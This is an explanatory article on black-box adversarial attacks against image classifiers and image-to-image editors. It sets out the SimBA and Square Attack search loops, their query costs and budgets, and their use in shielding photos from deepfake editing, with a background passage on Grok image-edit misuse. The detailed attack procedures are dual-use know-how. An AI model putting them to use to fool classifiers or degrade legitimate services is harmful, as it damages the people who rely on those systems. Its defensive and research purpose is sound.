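# Query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks on image-to-image generative models

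## What is an image-to-image model, and who attacks one?

An image-to-image model is a neural network that takes a picture and returns an altered version, such as the same face with blond hair, the same landscape in winter, or a sharper copy of a blurred photograph. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small change to the input picture, usually too faint for a person to notice, that spoils the output or cancels the edit. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's inner workings and can only send it pictures and look at what it returns. Each such exchange is a query. Queries take time, often cost money and can alert whoever runs the model, so researchers compare black-box attacks by how many queries they need and how often they succeed. Most of the methods used to search for an effective change come from earlier work on image classifiers, which return a label such as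 "cat" instead of a picture.

Papers usually write x for the input image, G for the model and G(x) for the output. If the user also supplies an instruction c, such as "blond hair", the output is G(x, c).

### The models

Most of the experiments concern face editors built as generative adversarial networks (GANs). To make a GAN, developers train two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) trained a single generator to change hair colour, gender or apparent age according to a label supplied with the photo. Earlier designs needed a separate generator for each ordered pair of categories, so four categories required twelve generators.

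*GANimation* (Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues, 2018) edits facial expressions. The user sets how strongly particular facial muscles contract through a list of numbers, and so can ask for half a smile. The generator produces a new colour for each pixel and a mask that sets how much of the original pixel to keep. Where the mask equals 1, the original photo is unchanged. Pumarola and colleagues had to add a penalty during training to keep the mask from drifting to 1 everywhere, because the generator would then have no effect, which is the ideal outcome for someone who wants to protect a photo.

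*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which trains without before-and-after pairs. It needs only two unsorted collections, such as photos of horses and photos of zebras. Training penalises the generator whenever a translation from horse to zebra and back fails to restore the original picture.

Restoration networks repair a picture without changing its content. A super-resolution network, for instance, adds plausible detail to a low-resolution image. The newest editors take written requests. Many of them are latent diffusion models, in which an encoder compresses the photo into a smaller array of numbers and a diffusion model, which forms images by removing noise in steps, works on that array. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-Image, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok,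 commercial editors that also take written requests but whose makers have not published the architectures.

### Perturbations, norms and access

The attacker adds a perturbation η to the input x, so the model receives x + η. To keep η faint, the attacker limits its size to a perturbation budget ε. Size is commonly measured by the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, √(η₁² + η₂² + …). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

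For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One perturbation changes the pixels by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. Its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and its L∞ norm is 0.04. Another perturbation brightens all four pixels by 0.025. Its L2 norm is also 0.05, but its L∞ norm is only 0.025. An L∞ budget of 0.03 would therefore allow the second perturbation but not the first, while any L2 budget would allow both or neither.

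The gap widens with the size of the image. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size Choi and colleagues trained on, holds 49,152 numbers. A change of 0.05 to each has an L2 norm of about 11. An attacker with an L2 budget of 5 could shift every number by about 0.02, or turn eight pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Budgets in different norms are therefore hard to compare across papers, and neither norm measures what a person would notice.

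What the attacker knows about the model matters even more than the budget. An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and weights, and can therefore compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which a chosen measure of damage changes as each number in the input changes. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all 49,152 rates. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) also describes a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the model but not the processing, such as blurring, that someone may apply to the photo before it reaches the model.

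In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation without using the target model. They use the gradients of a surrogate, a model they do have, and rely on the perturbation also working against the target. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) classify transfer and surrogate methods as "black-box" in their benchmark of defences against deepfakes, whereas Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks*, use the term for an attacker who queries the target. Because the two settings differ, a black-box result in one sense is not evidence about the other.

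### Who the attacker is

In most of this literature, the attacker is trying to protect the person in the photograph. The owner of a photo adds a perturbation before posting it, so that anyone who later feeds the photo to an editor gets back either a ruined picture or the original. This practice is called disruption, immunisation or proactive defence, among other names. Papers differ in whom they call the adversary. Nasery and colleagues use the word for the person who edits the photo, while the 2023 paper by Ruiz and colleagues uses it for both the operator of the deepfake network and the person who attacks that network. In the technical sense, the attacker is whoever perturbs the input, for whatever reason.

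Events involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, show why people want such protection. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada describes them in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December 2025, five months after an upgrade that made Grok better at preserving a person's likeness, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button for pictures on the social network X, including those posted by other users. In the days that followed, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, some by using innocuous terms such as "paint" or "floss" in their requests.

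Estimates of the volume differ. The New York Times (2026) counted at least 1.8 million posts with sexualised images of women, or at least 41 percent of the posts it reviewed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a statistical model to estimate just over three million images of men, women or children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the figure but concluded that the images were on the platforms and that the companies had no valid consent from the people depicted. X and xAI disagreed, arguing that users bear the primary responsibility for what they generate. The companies promised quarterly reports and outside audits of their safeguards, according to a news release from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026). Two US state attorneys general have since sued several of Musk's companies (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode'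 built to produce nudity*, 2026).

The people in the photographs had no control over the filters, and the regulator's findings came five months after the damage. A photo's owner can apply a perturbation alone and in advance, but it does not protect photos that are already online.

The same methods can do harm. Someone who can alter the pictures that reach a legitimate service can degrade its results. *Disrupting Deepfakes* cites an attack by Wang, Cho and Yoon on networks that translate traffic scenes, which they framed around autonomous driving. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) concerns super-resolution networks that draw detail from a second, reference picture. A perturbation of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 lowered the fidelity of the output by 3.6 decibels in one network and 5.0 in another. Random noise of the same size had little effect, which means that the damage comes from the careful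 choice of η.

### The white-box work of 2020

Research on protecting faces in this way began with white-box access. In 2020 Ruiz and colleagues applied attacks devised for classifiers to image translation networks, and at about the same time Yeh and colleagues did similar work on the translation networks CycleGAN and pix2pixHD. The simplest of these attacks, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every number in the image by ε in the direction that increases the damage. The iterative version takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the result whenever it exceeds the budget. Projected gradient descent, as Ruiz and colleagues adapted it, differs from the iterative version only in starting from a random point within the budget.

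Ruiz and colleagues measured damage as the distance between the spoiled output and the normal one. They counted an attack as successful when this distance reached 0.05, where they found the distortions very noticeable. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, twenty iterative steps succeeded on every image they tried with StarGAN, pix2pixHD and CycleGAN. A single step also succeeded on every StarGAN image, but on only about a fifth of the CycleGAN images. The samples were small, with 50 photos for StarGAN and at most 100 pictures for each CycleGAN task, but a 100 percent success rate on three architectures leaves little doubt that the weakness is real.

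GANimation was harder to attack. The iterative attack succeeded in 35 percent of cases at the same budget and in 94 percent at double that budget. A plausible reason is that GANimation's mask copies much of the photo straight into the output, which leaves less of the picture open to distortion.

An owner who knows the model still does not know which edit a stranger will request. Ruiz and colleagues also tested this on GANimation, with more steps. A perturbation succeeded in 69 percent of cases when it was computed for the expression the editor then used, and in 46 percent when it was computed for a different one. When they cycled through all the expressions while computing the perturbation, the rate rose to 76 percent, so the owner does not necessarily need to know the edit in advance.

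They also tried to make the network return the photo unchanged, which their 2023 paper calls a neutralising attack, as opposed to a distortion attack. The perturbation reduced the average distance between GANimation's input and output from 0.0215 to below 0.0001 for the expression it was made for, and to about 0.0003 for a different one. At least for this network, a perturbation that cancels an edit seems to transfer between expressions more easily than one that distorts it.

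All of these results rest on gradients, which most owners of photos cannot get. Computing a gradient means running the network backwards, layer by layer, and that requires the weights. An online service keeps its weights on its own servers. The user of an app such as FaceApp, an example from Ruiz and colleagues (2023), sends a picture and receives a picture. Open-source editors are the exception, because anyone can download them, and Nasery and colleagues accept that white-box protection already works well there. But the person who misuses the photo chooses the editor, and may well prefer a commercial one for its better results.

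Transfer, the obvious way around this, has worked poorly so far. Nasery and colleagues found that perturbations computed on open models did not protect photos against the commercial editors they tested. Baek and colleagues report that performance drops severely when the target's architecture differs from the one used to build the defence, and they interpret top white-box scores as a sign of overfitting to one model. Training a surrogate to imitate the target is possible in principle, but a private person with a holiday photo lacks both requirements given in the 2023 paper by Ruiz and colleagues: rough knowledge of the target's type and task, and tens of thousands of labelled images that resemble its training data.

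The remaining option is to query the target itself, even though commercial services charge for queries and take time to answer them. A query returns an image but no gradient, so the attacker has to try changes to the input and compare the results to find out which ones help.

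## How does SimBA find a perturbation one direction at a time?

SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) searches without a gradient by making one small change to an image at a time and keeping it only if it helps. Guo, Gardner and colleagues introduced this attack on image classifiers in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and they offered it as a baseline for later methods.

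A classifier assigns a probability to each of its classes, such as 0.90 to "cat" and 0.04 to "fox", and its label is the class with the highest probability. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, divides query attacks into score-based ones, which use these probabilities, and decision-based ones, which use only the label. SimBA is score-based. Any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack, so the attacker tries to lower the probability of the true class. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to raise the probability of one particular wrong class until it becomes the label.

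### The search loop

Before starting, the attacker chooses a step size ε and a set Q of directions. A direction q is an array of numbers with the same shape as the image, so adding εq alters the image slightly in one fixed pattern. Here ε is the length of a single step and not the budget for the whole perturbation, which Guo and colleagues call ρ. The perturbation η starts at zero, and an untargeted attack then runs as follows:

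1. Query the unaltered image x and note the probability of the true class.
2. Draw a direction q at random from those in Q that have not yet come up.
3. Query x + η + εq. If the probability of the true class has fallen, add εq to η and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise query x + η − εq. If the probability has fallen, subtract εq from η.
5. If neither sign helped, leave η as it is. In either case, return to step 2.

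The loop ends when another class overtakes the true one or when the query budget runs out.

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.900. The attacker adds εq to the image and gets 0.904, which is worse, then tries subtracting εq instead and gets 0.897. The attacker keeps the subtraction and next tries to get below 0.897. Each reduction is tiny, but a few hundred can be enough to change the label.

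The method works because a network's output is roughly linear over very short distances. If adding a pattern raises the probability a little, subtracting it will usually lower the probability by about as much. The attacker can therefore use two queries to learn whether the probability rises or falls in that direction. Guo and colleagues argue that this crude information is enough because most images lie close to a boundary between classes, so the attacker does not need to take the shortest route across.

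The second query is often unnecessary. If the first sign succeeded exactly half the time, SimBA would average 1.5 queries per direction. Guo and colleagues report between 1.4 and 1.5, depending on the data and the model.

### Why the directions are orthogonal

The directions in Q are orthonormal. Each has an L2 norm of 1, and any two are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products gives zero. The attacker draws directions without replacement, using each at most once.

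Both rules prevent waste. If the same direction came up twice with opposite signs, the second step would undo the first and waste the queries spent on both. With the same sign, the two steps would produce a perturbation of norm 2ε, compared with about 1.41ε for two orthogonal steps. Directions that partly overlap would cause the same problems to a lesser degree.

Orthogonality also gives a simple limit on the size of the perturbation. After T directions, the perturbation is the sum

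η = α₁q₁ + α₂q₂ + … + α_T q_T,

where each α is ε, −ε or, for a skipped direction, 0. Squaring the norm of this sum produces two kinds of terms. The products of different directions are all zero because the directions are orthogonal. The product of each direction with itself is 1, which leaves

‖η‖₂² = α₁² + α₂² + … + α_T² ≤ T·ε².

Taking the square root gives ‖η‖₂ ≤ √T·ε, with equality when the attacker has skipped no direction. For example, with ε = 0.2 and 600 updates, the norm is at most 0.2 × √600, or about 4.9. At 1.45 queries per update, those updates take about 870 queries.

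In practice, the norms were smaller than this calculation suggests. Guo and colleagues measured an average norm of 3.98 for the version of SimBA that changes single pixels, which corresponds to about 400 accepted steps. This version used an average of 1,665 queries, which corresponds to trying more than 1,100 directions. Part of the gap comes from averaging over images that differ greatly in difficulty. Skipped directions probably explain some of the rest, since each uses two queries and adds nothing to the norm.

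The bound also shows the trade-off in choosing the step size ε. Within a total norm of 5, a step of 0.2 allows 625 updates and a step of 0.1 allows 2,500. Guo and colleagues found that the average fall in probability is almost proportional to the step size. Halving ε therefore roughly doubles the updates needed for a given fall, but shrinks the resulting perturbation by a factor of about 1.4. An attacker who pays for each query will prefer large steps unless invisibility matters more.

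However, SimBA cannot favour the better directions. It accepts any step that lowers the probability, even slightly, and every accepted step adds the same amount to the perturbation's squared norm.

### Single pixels or smooth waves

The bound holds for any orthonormal set, and Guo and colleagues tested two such sets. One is the pixel basis, in which each direction is one colour value of one pixel. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 such values. In the example above, 600 updates would change only 0.4 percent of them, but each by 0.2, a fifth of the full brightness range. The resulting perturbation is a scatter of sharp dots with an L∞ norm of 0.2, four times the budget that Ruiz and colleagues allowed in their main white-box tests on face editors in 2020.

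The cosine basis consists of wave patterns that cover the whole image. It comes from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. For an image with sides of d pixels, the pattern numbered (j₁, j₂) has at row i₁ and column i₂ the value

N · cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] · cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d],

where the constant N scales the pattern to a norm of 1. Small values of j₁ and j₂ give broad, soft bands of light and dark, and large values give fine stripes. A step of 0.2 spreads so thinly over 224 by 224 pixels that no pixel changes by more than 0.0018, less than half of one brightness level out of 255. If the attacker had to submit ordinary image files, which store whole brightness levels, rounding would erase the first step completely. The attack would then need a larger ε.

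Guo and colleagues kept only the low frequencies, following *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018). That paper starts from the observation, also used in JPEG, that most of the recognisable content of a photograph lies in its low frequencies, so classifiers should be especially sensitive to changes there. To test this, Guo, Frank and Weinberger added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often a ResNet-50 classifier changed its label. The label changed most often when the noise was confined to the lowest eighth of frequencies along each side of the image, although this leaves only one sixty-fourth of all directions, and least often when the noise was unrestricted.

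SimBA also benefits from using low-frequency cosine directions. In the 2019 tests on ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a step lowered the probability of the true class for 98 percent of the cosine directions, compared with 73 percent of the pixel directions, so an attacker using cosine directions wastes fewer queries. The probability also fell more per step on average with cosine directions.

The drawback is that some images have no suitable perturbation among so few directions. Guo, Frank and Weinberger showed this with a white-box attack, which rarely misses a suitable perturbation when one exists. It succeeded on every image when they restricted it to 2,352 low-frequency directions, on 95.5 percent with 588, and on 56 percent with 147. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker add in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) that the restriction helps when the budget is tight but hinders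 an attack that would succeed consistently without it.

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by starting SimBA-DCT, the cosine version of SimBA, with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adding another thirty-second whenever it had used them all. It still failed on some images that the pixel version succeeded on. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels, the waves had no advantage. Targeted attacks there took a median of 312 queries with waves and 297 with pixels, and both versions always succeeded. Narrowing the search helps much less when each image has only 3,072 numbers.

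### Results on ImageNet

For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues drew 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, since a misclassified one would count as a success without any perturbation. They used a step size of 0.2 throughout and allowed 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones, with the target class chosen at random.

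The median untargeted attack on ResNet-50 took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with cosine waves. Targeted attacks took far more, with medians of 7,038 for pixels and 4,854 for waves. One picture needed only 36 queries with waves, but a small number of pictures needed many thousands, which raises the average well above the median. For targeted attacks, waves had a higher average than pixels (8,824 queries against 7,899) despite their lower median, because they were slower on the hard pictures.

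Guo and colleagues compared these results with those of earlier attacks. The boundary attack, Opt-attack and LFBA (the low-frequency boundary attack from the 2018 paper) are decision-based. Like SimBA, QL-attack and Bandits-TD use probabilities, but they estimate a gradient from them. The figures are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Average queries | Average L2 norm | Success rate |
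|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | label | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Opt-attack | label | 71,100 | 6.98 | 100% |
| LFBA | label | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| QL-attack | probabilities | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits-TD | probabilities | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA (pixels) | probabilities | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA-DCT (waves) | probabilities | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

SimBA needed a quarter to a third as many queries as Bandits-TD, its closest rival, and produced smaller perturbations. The comparison with the first three attacks is less meaningful because they work with much less information. The boundary attack and LFBA also start from a heavily altered image that the classifier already misclassifies and then shrink the perturbation, so their success rate is always 100 percent.

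SimBA's lead was smaller in the targeted setting. QL-attack averaged 20,614 queries, and AutoZOOM, another score-based attack, averaged 13,525, though the AutoZOOM figure comes from its own paper and is for a different classifier, Inception v3. The pixel version of SimBA succeeded on every image. The cosine version failed on 3.5 percent of images according to the SimBA paper's table, and on about 2.5 percent according to its text.

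The number of queries needed also depended on the classifier. SimBA fooled DenseNet-121 on almost every picture within 6,000 queries when it changed pixels and within 4,000 when it changed waves. Inception v3 was harder to fool, and some pictures required more than 10,000 queries.

### A test on a commercial service

Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, an online image-labeling service. It returned scores for only the top labels, so they could not track the probability of one chosen class throughout the attack. Instead, they tried to remove the original top three labels from the list and used the highest score among those three as the loss.

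On 50 random pictures, SimBA succeeded about 70 percent of the time within 5,000 calls, compared with 25 percent for LFBA. At $1.50 per 1,000 calls, each picture cost at most $7.50. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. In the paper's main example, the service labelled an altered picture of camera equipment "Weapon" and "Gun", each at 94 percent. It had already given the original picture both labels, at 53 and 61 percent, so the attack mainly raised the scores of existing labels.

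The test shows that SimBA does not need a full list of probabilities. It can use any number that changes smoothly with small changes in the input. For an image-to-image model, the attacker can compute such a number from the returned image.

### Later tests with fixed budgets

The success rates Guo and colleagues reported in 2019 look less impressive when the perturbation has to stay within a fixed size. They limited the number of iterations but did not cap the norm separately. 10,000 iterations with a step size of 0.2 allow a norm of up to 20, although the average was far lower.

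*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reran the cosine version of SimBA with an L2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. It failed on 12.7 percent of the pictures for ResNet-50, 7.9 percent for VGG-16 and 35.5 percent for Inception v3. Bandits, which SimBA had clearly beaten before, now failed less often on ResNet-50 and Inception v3. SimBA still used fewer queries on average when it succeeded, but its median on ResNet-50 was 467, compared with 392 for Bandits. Much of SimBA's original lead in reliability therefore depended on the missing cap.

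L∞ limits are harder still for the pixel version. A limit of 0.05 rules out changing any pixel by 0.2, so each step can be at most a quarter of that size. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) tested SimBA under this limit in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. It succeeded on 84.8 percent of the pictures for Inception v3, with a median of 1,021 queries. On ViT-B/16, a newer transformer-based classifier, it succeeded on 80.4 percent, with a median of 690.

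In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) set a stricter L∞ limit of about 0.03 and used a cosine basis built from 8-by-8-pixel blocks. Success ranged from 85 percent on the small classifier ResNet-18 to 43 percent on ResNet-50. On two classifiers trained to resist such attacks, it was between 22 and 28 percent.

Tariolle and Yger attribute many of the failures to the loss. An untargeted attack lowers the probability of "cat" but does not determine which class gains from it. With 1,000 classes, the gain can be spread among many of them, and successive steps may favour different ones without any overtaking "cat". They call this class drift. To prevent it, they run SimBA as usual for a few iterations, then switch to raising the probability of whichever wrong class is most likely at that point. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 43 to 70 percent without changing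 the search itself. Targeting a random wrong class instead reduced it to 14 percent.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020), by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, introduced SimBA++, which changes the directions from single pixels to small, blurred spots but still tests both signs. The gradients of a surrogate model determine where the spots are most likely to go.

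Andriushchenko and colleagues object to SimBA's design because each step is small and no later step can undo a poor one, since all directions are orthogonal. Their attack also makes random changes, but it can overwrite earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues found this attack the strongest of the random-search attacks, among which they include SimBA.

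## How does Square Attack search at random?

Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of an image and keeps a change only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. Like SimBA, it uses the classifier's scores and needs no gradient. Its underlying method, random search, comes from control engineering. Rastrigin (1960), in *Extremum control by means of random scan*, proposed a version for tuning systems with many adjustable parameters and described a device that carried it out.

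### Rastrigin's rule

The basic rule of random search is to draw a random point at a fixed distance from the current point and evaluate the function there. If the value is lower, the search moves to the new point. Otherwise it stays and draws again. Rastrigin analysed this rule in 1963, and *Minimization by Random Search Techniques* (Solis and Wets, 1981) describes it in its review of the field.

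The term "random search" also covers blind random search, the subject of *Blind Random Search with Noisy Measurements* (2026), in which every candidate is independent of previous results. Rastrigin's rule generates each candidate from the best point so far, which is usually faster but can leave the search stuck where no nearby point is better.

Rastrigin also proved that on a linear function of more than two variables, his rule descends faster than changing one variable at a time. The pixel version of SimBA resembles the slower method. SimBA also tries the opposite sign after a failure, as a 1972 method by Lawrence and Steiglitz did, and Solis and Wets recommend this on empirical grounds. But Lawrence and Steiglitz found that changing one variable at a time converged faster near a minimum, so Rastrigin's result does not settle which method is better for images.

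The bigger obstacle is the number of variables. Solis and Wets ran random search on a simple bowl-shaped function with 2 to 10 variables. Their better variant needed about 35 evaluations per variable to reduce the distance from the minimum to a thousandth of its starting value. At that rate, a 224 by 224 pixel colour photo, which has 150,528 variables, would require more than five million queries. An attacker only has to change the label, not reach a minimum, but steps in arbitrary directions would still waste most of the queries. Square Attack therefore draws its steps from a small family of patterns that tend to affect image classifiers.

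### The search loop

Andriushchenko and colleagues measure progress with the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. If the true class, "cat", scores 8.1 and the next highest, "fox", scores 5.6, the margin is 2.5. A negative margin means the classifier has misclassified the image. For targeted attacks they use the cross-entropy loss instead, which falls as the probability of the target class rises.

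An untargeted attack runs as follows:

1. Add a starting perturbation that already uses the full budget, query the result x̂ and note its margin.
2. Look up the current side length h in a schedule and pick a random position for a square of that size.
3. Draw a random change δ for the square.
4. Project x̂ + δ onto the allowed set, which means moving it to an image that respects both the budget and the brightness range from 0 to 1.
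5. Query the projected image. If the margin has fallen, this image becomes the new x̂. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2 until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

Each proposal takes one query, whereas SimBA may need two for a direction. The L∞ and L2 versions use this same loop but start from different perturbations and sample δ differently.

### The L∞ version

The L∞ version starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each column in each of the three colour channels, the attacker randomly picks ε or −ε and adds it to every pixel in that column. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because earlier work by Yin and others had found that convolutional networks are sensitive to them.

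Each proposal then changes the pixels in one square. For each colour channel, the attacker draws one random sign and adds either 2ε or −2ε to that channel for every pixel in the square. A colour image has three channels, so there are eight possible combinations of signs at each position.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the new sign for the red channel is positive, so the attack adds 2ε, or 0.10, to the red value of every pixel in the square. One pixel had a red value of 0.60 in the original photo and is now at 0.55. Adding 0.10 takes it to 0.65, the top of its allowed range. Its neighbour, also 0.60 originally, is already at 0.65. Adding 0.10 takes it to 0.75, and the projection returns it to 0.65. Both pixels end at the original value plus ε, whatever their values were before the step. A step of 2ε is just large enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.

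Every number in the image therefore stays ε above or below its original value throughout the attack, except where the photo is too close to black or white to allow the full change. Andriushchenko and colleagues, like the developers of an earlier attack, had observed that successful L∞ perturbations nearly always have this form. This is also expected if the classifier is roughly linear at this scale, because a linear function reaches its minimum when every pixel is at one end of its allowed range.

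A later square can repaint an earlier one, so the search can correct its mistakes, unlike SimBA. Square Attack's steps are also much larger. In the ImageNet tests, the first squares on a 224-by-224 image were 50 pixels wide and covered 7,500 numbers. About half of these already have the new sign, so the proposal changes roughly 3,750 numbers by 0.1 each. That step has an L2 norm of about 6, compared with 0.2 for SimBA's steps.

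The drawback is that Square Attack's perturbation is always as large as the budget permits. With ε at 0.05, its L2 norm is about 19 from the first query. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared Square Attack with a general-purpose optimiser on 100 pictures from each of three datasets. Square Attack succeeded on every picture, but its perturbations were substantially larger. The optimiser matched its success rate on two datasets of small images but had a lower rate on ImageNet. An attacker who wants the faintest possible perturbation would have to rerun Square Attack with smaller budgets.

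### The L2 version

An L2 budget limits the total size of the perturbation across the image, so an attacker already at the limit can enlarge the change in one place only by reducing it elsewhere. The L2 version of Square Attack randomly places two windows of equal size, erases the perturbation in the second, and uses the freed budget in the first.

The attack tracks its budget using squared norms, which add up across separate parts of an image. Suppose a greyscale image has a budget of 5, and the perturbation has a norm of 0.8 in the first of two non-overlapping windows and 0.6 in the second. Their squared norms sum to 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The attacker sets the second window to zero and rescales the first to a norm of √1 = 1, which leaves the total norm at 5. If the projection had earlier cut off changes that went beyond black or white, some of the budget would be unused, and the attacker would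 add that to the first window too. With 0.44 of squared norm unused, the new norm would be √(1 + 0.44) = 1.2.

The first window keeps part of its old perturbation. The attacker scales the old pattern to a norm of 1, adds or subtracts a new pattern of the same norm, and rescales the sum to the available amount. In a colour image, each channel gets its own random sign.

The new pattern has two halves with opposite signs, one bright and one dark, placed either side by side or one above the other. Each half is strongest at its centre and fades towards its edges. The code in Torchattacks, a software library of adversarial attacks, builds each half by adding together rectangles of increasing size around the centre. The smallest has a height of 1, the next ¼, the next 1/9 and so on. They all overlap at the centre, and only the largest reaches the rim. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this shape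 because L2 perturbations tend to concentrate on a few areas, and they found that strong contrast between the halves reduced the number of queries. The starting perturbation is a five-by-five grid of these patterns, scaled to the full budget.

### How large the squares are

A square's side length depends on one parameter, p, the fraction of the image's pixels that the square covers. For an image of w by w pixels, the side is √(p·w²), rounded to a whole number. Andriushchenko and colleagues started with p = 0.05 for the L∞ attacks on ImageNet and halved it at fixed points in the search. In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the first squares therefore cover about 3,277 of the 65,536 pixels and have sides of about 57 pixels. Each halving of p divides the side by √2.

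| After iteration | p | Side in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.0125 | 29 |
| 200 | 0.00625 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.003125 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 0.0015625 | 10 |

Square Attack halves the side again after 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations, bringing it down to 4. This schedule is for a budget of 10,000 queries and lengthens or shortens with the budget. Large squares make quick progress at first, when many changes still help. Later, a large square would overwrite too much of what already works, and only small corrections are likely to lower the margin.

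The Torchattacks implementation differs slightly from the published schedule. It halves p one extra time, after iteration 500, and its default p is 0.8, which would make the first squares 229 pixels wide on the same image. Anyone comparing query counts needs to know which settings produced them.

The exact timing of the halvings seems to matter little. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) tried two other schedules of nine halvings each. One slightly reduced the average number of queries on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 but raised it from 218 to 236 on Inception v3. The other, which shrank the squares faster at the start, was worse on all three models. Wang also tried placing several squares in each proposal. Two squares made almost no difference, while sixteen roughly doubled the queries, from 218 to 431 on Inception v3 and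 from 78 to 194 on ResNet-50. A likely reason is that each query then tests many changes at once, so the loop discards good changes along with bad ones.

### What the convergence proof covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence result for random search in a simplified setting. The attacker minimises a function g over all images, with no budget and no limits on brightness, by drawing a change δ and keeping it if g falls. Write E for the average over random draws, ⟨δ, v⟩ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ∇g for the gradient. The proof assumes the following:

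- The function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- The changes average to zero, E[δ] = 0.
- Their size is limited by a step size γ, so that E‖δ‖₂² ≤ Aγ² for some constant A.
- They respond to every direction v, so that E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ Bγ‖v‖₂ for some constant B above zero.

Smoothness limits how far g can rise above a straight-line forecast:

g(x + δ) ≤ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), δ⟩ + (L/2)‖δ‖₂².

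Because the changes average to zero, the middle term's positive and negative values cancel out over many draws. The loop rejects increases, so only the negative half counts, and that half averages −½E|⟨∇g(x), δ⟩|. With the last two assumptions, each step therefore lowers g on average by at least

½Bγ‖∇g(x)‖₂ − ½LAγ².

Adding this up over T steps of size γ = γ₀/√T gives a bound on the smallest average gradient norm along the way:

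min E‖∇g‖₂ ≤ (2 / (γ₀B√T)) · (g(x₀) − E[g(x_T)] + ½γ₀²AL).

The right-hand side halves each time the number of steps T quadruples. With enough steps, the search reaches points where the gradient is almost zero. Such a point may still have a positive margin, so the result does not guarantee an adversarial image.

The last assumption fails for the L∞ version of Square Attack. If the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel like a chessboard, a square with an even side covers as many +1s as −1s. The attack changes the whole square by the same amount in each channel, so the products cancel and ⟨δ, v⟩ is zero at every position. A search with such squares therefore cannot detect the gradient, and no positive B satisfies the condition.

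To get around this, Andriushchenko and colleagues prove the assumption for a variant of their attack. The variant also changes one square at a time but draws a separate sign for every pixel and channel, so some of its draws line up with any pattern, including the chessboard. The variant covered by the proof is slower, averaging 153 queries on ResNet-50 in their tests, against 73 for the actual L∞ version. The proof also ignores the budget, and many classifiers are not smooth, because common building blocks such as the ReLU function have kinks.

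In *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods*, Lucchi, Orvieto and Solomou (2021) prove that standard random search methods reach second-order stationary points, where the gradient is zero and a further condition rules out many saddle points. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Square Attack's low query counts must therefore come from the choice of squares and from how easily classifiers fail.

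### Why squares work on convolutional networks

A convolutional network first slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, 3 by 3 pixels in VGG-16. At each position, it multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results. In the worst case, an attacker who does not know the weights can change the filter's output most by altering every pixel under it. For a given number of altered pixels, the best shape is therefore the one that covers the whole filter at the most positions.

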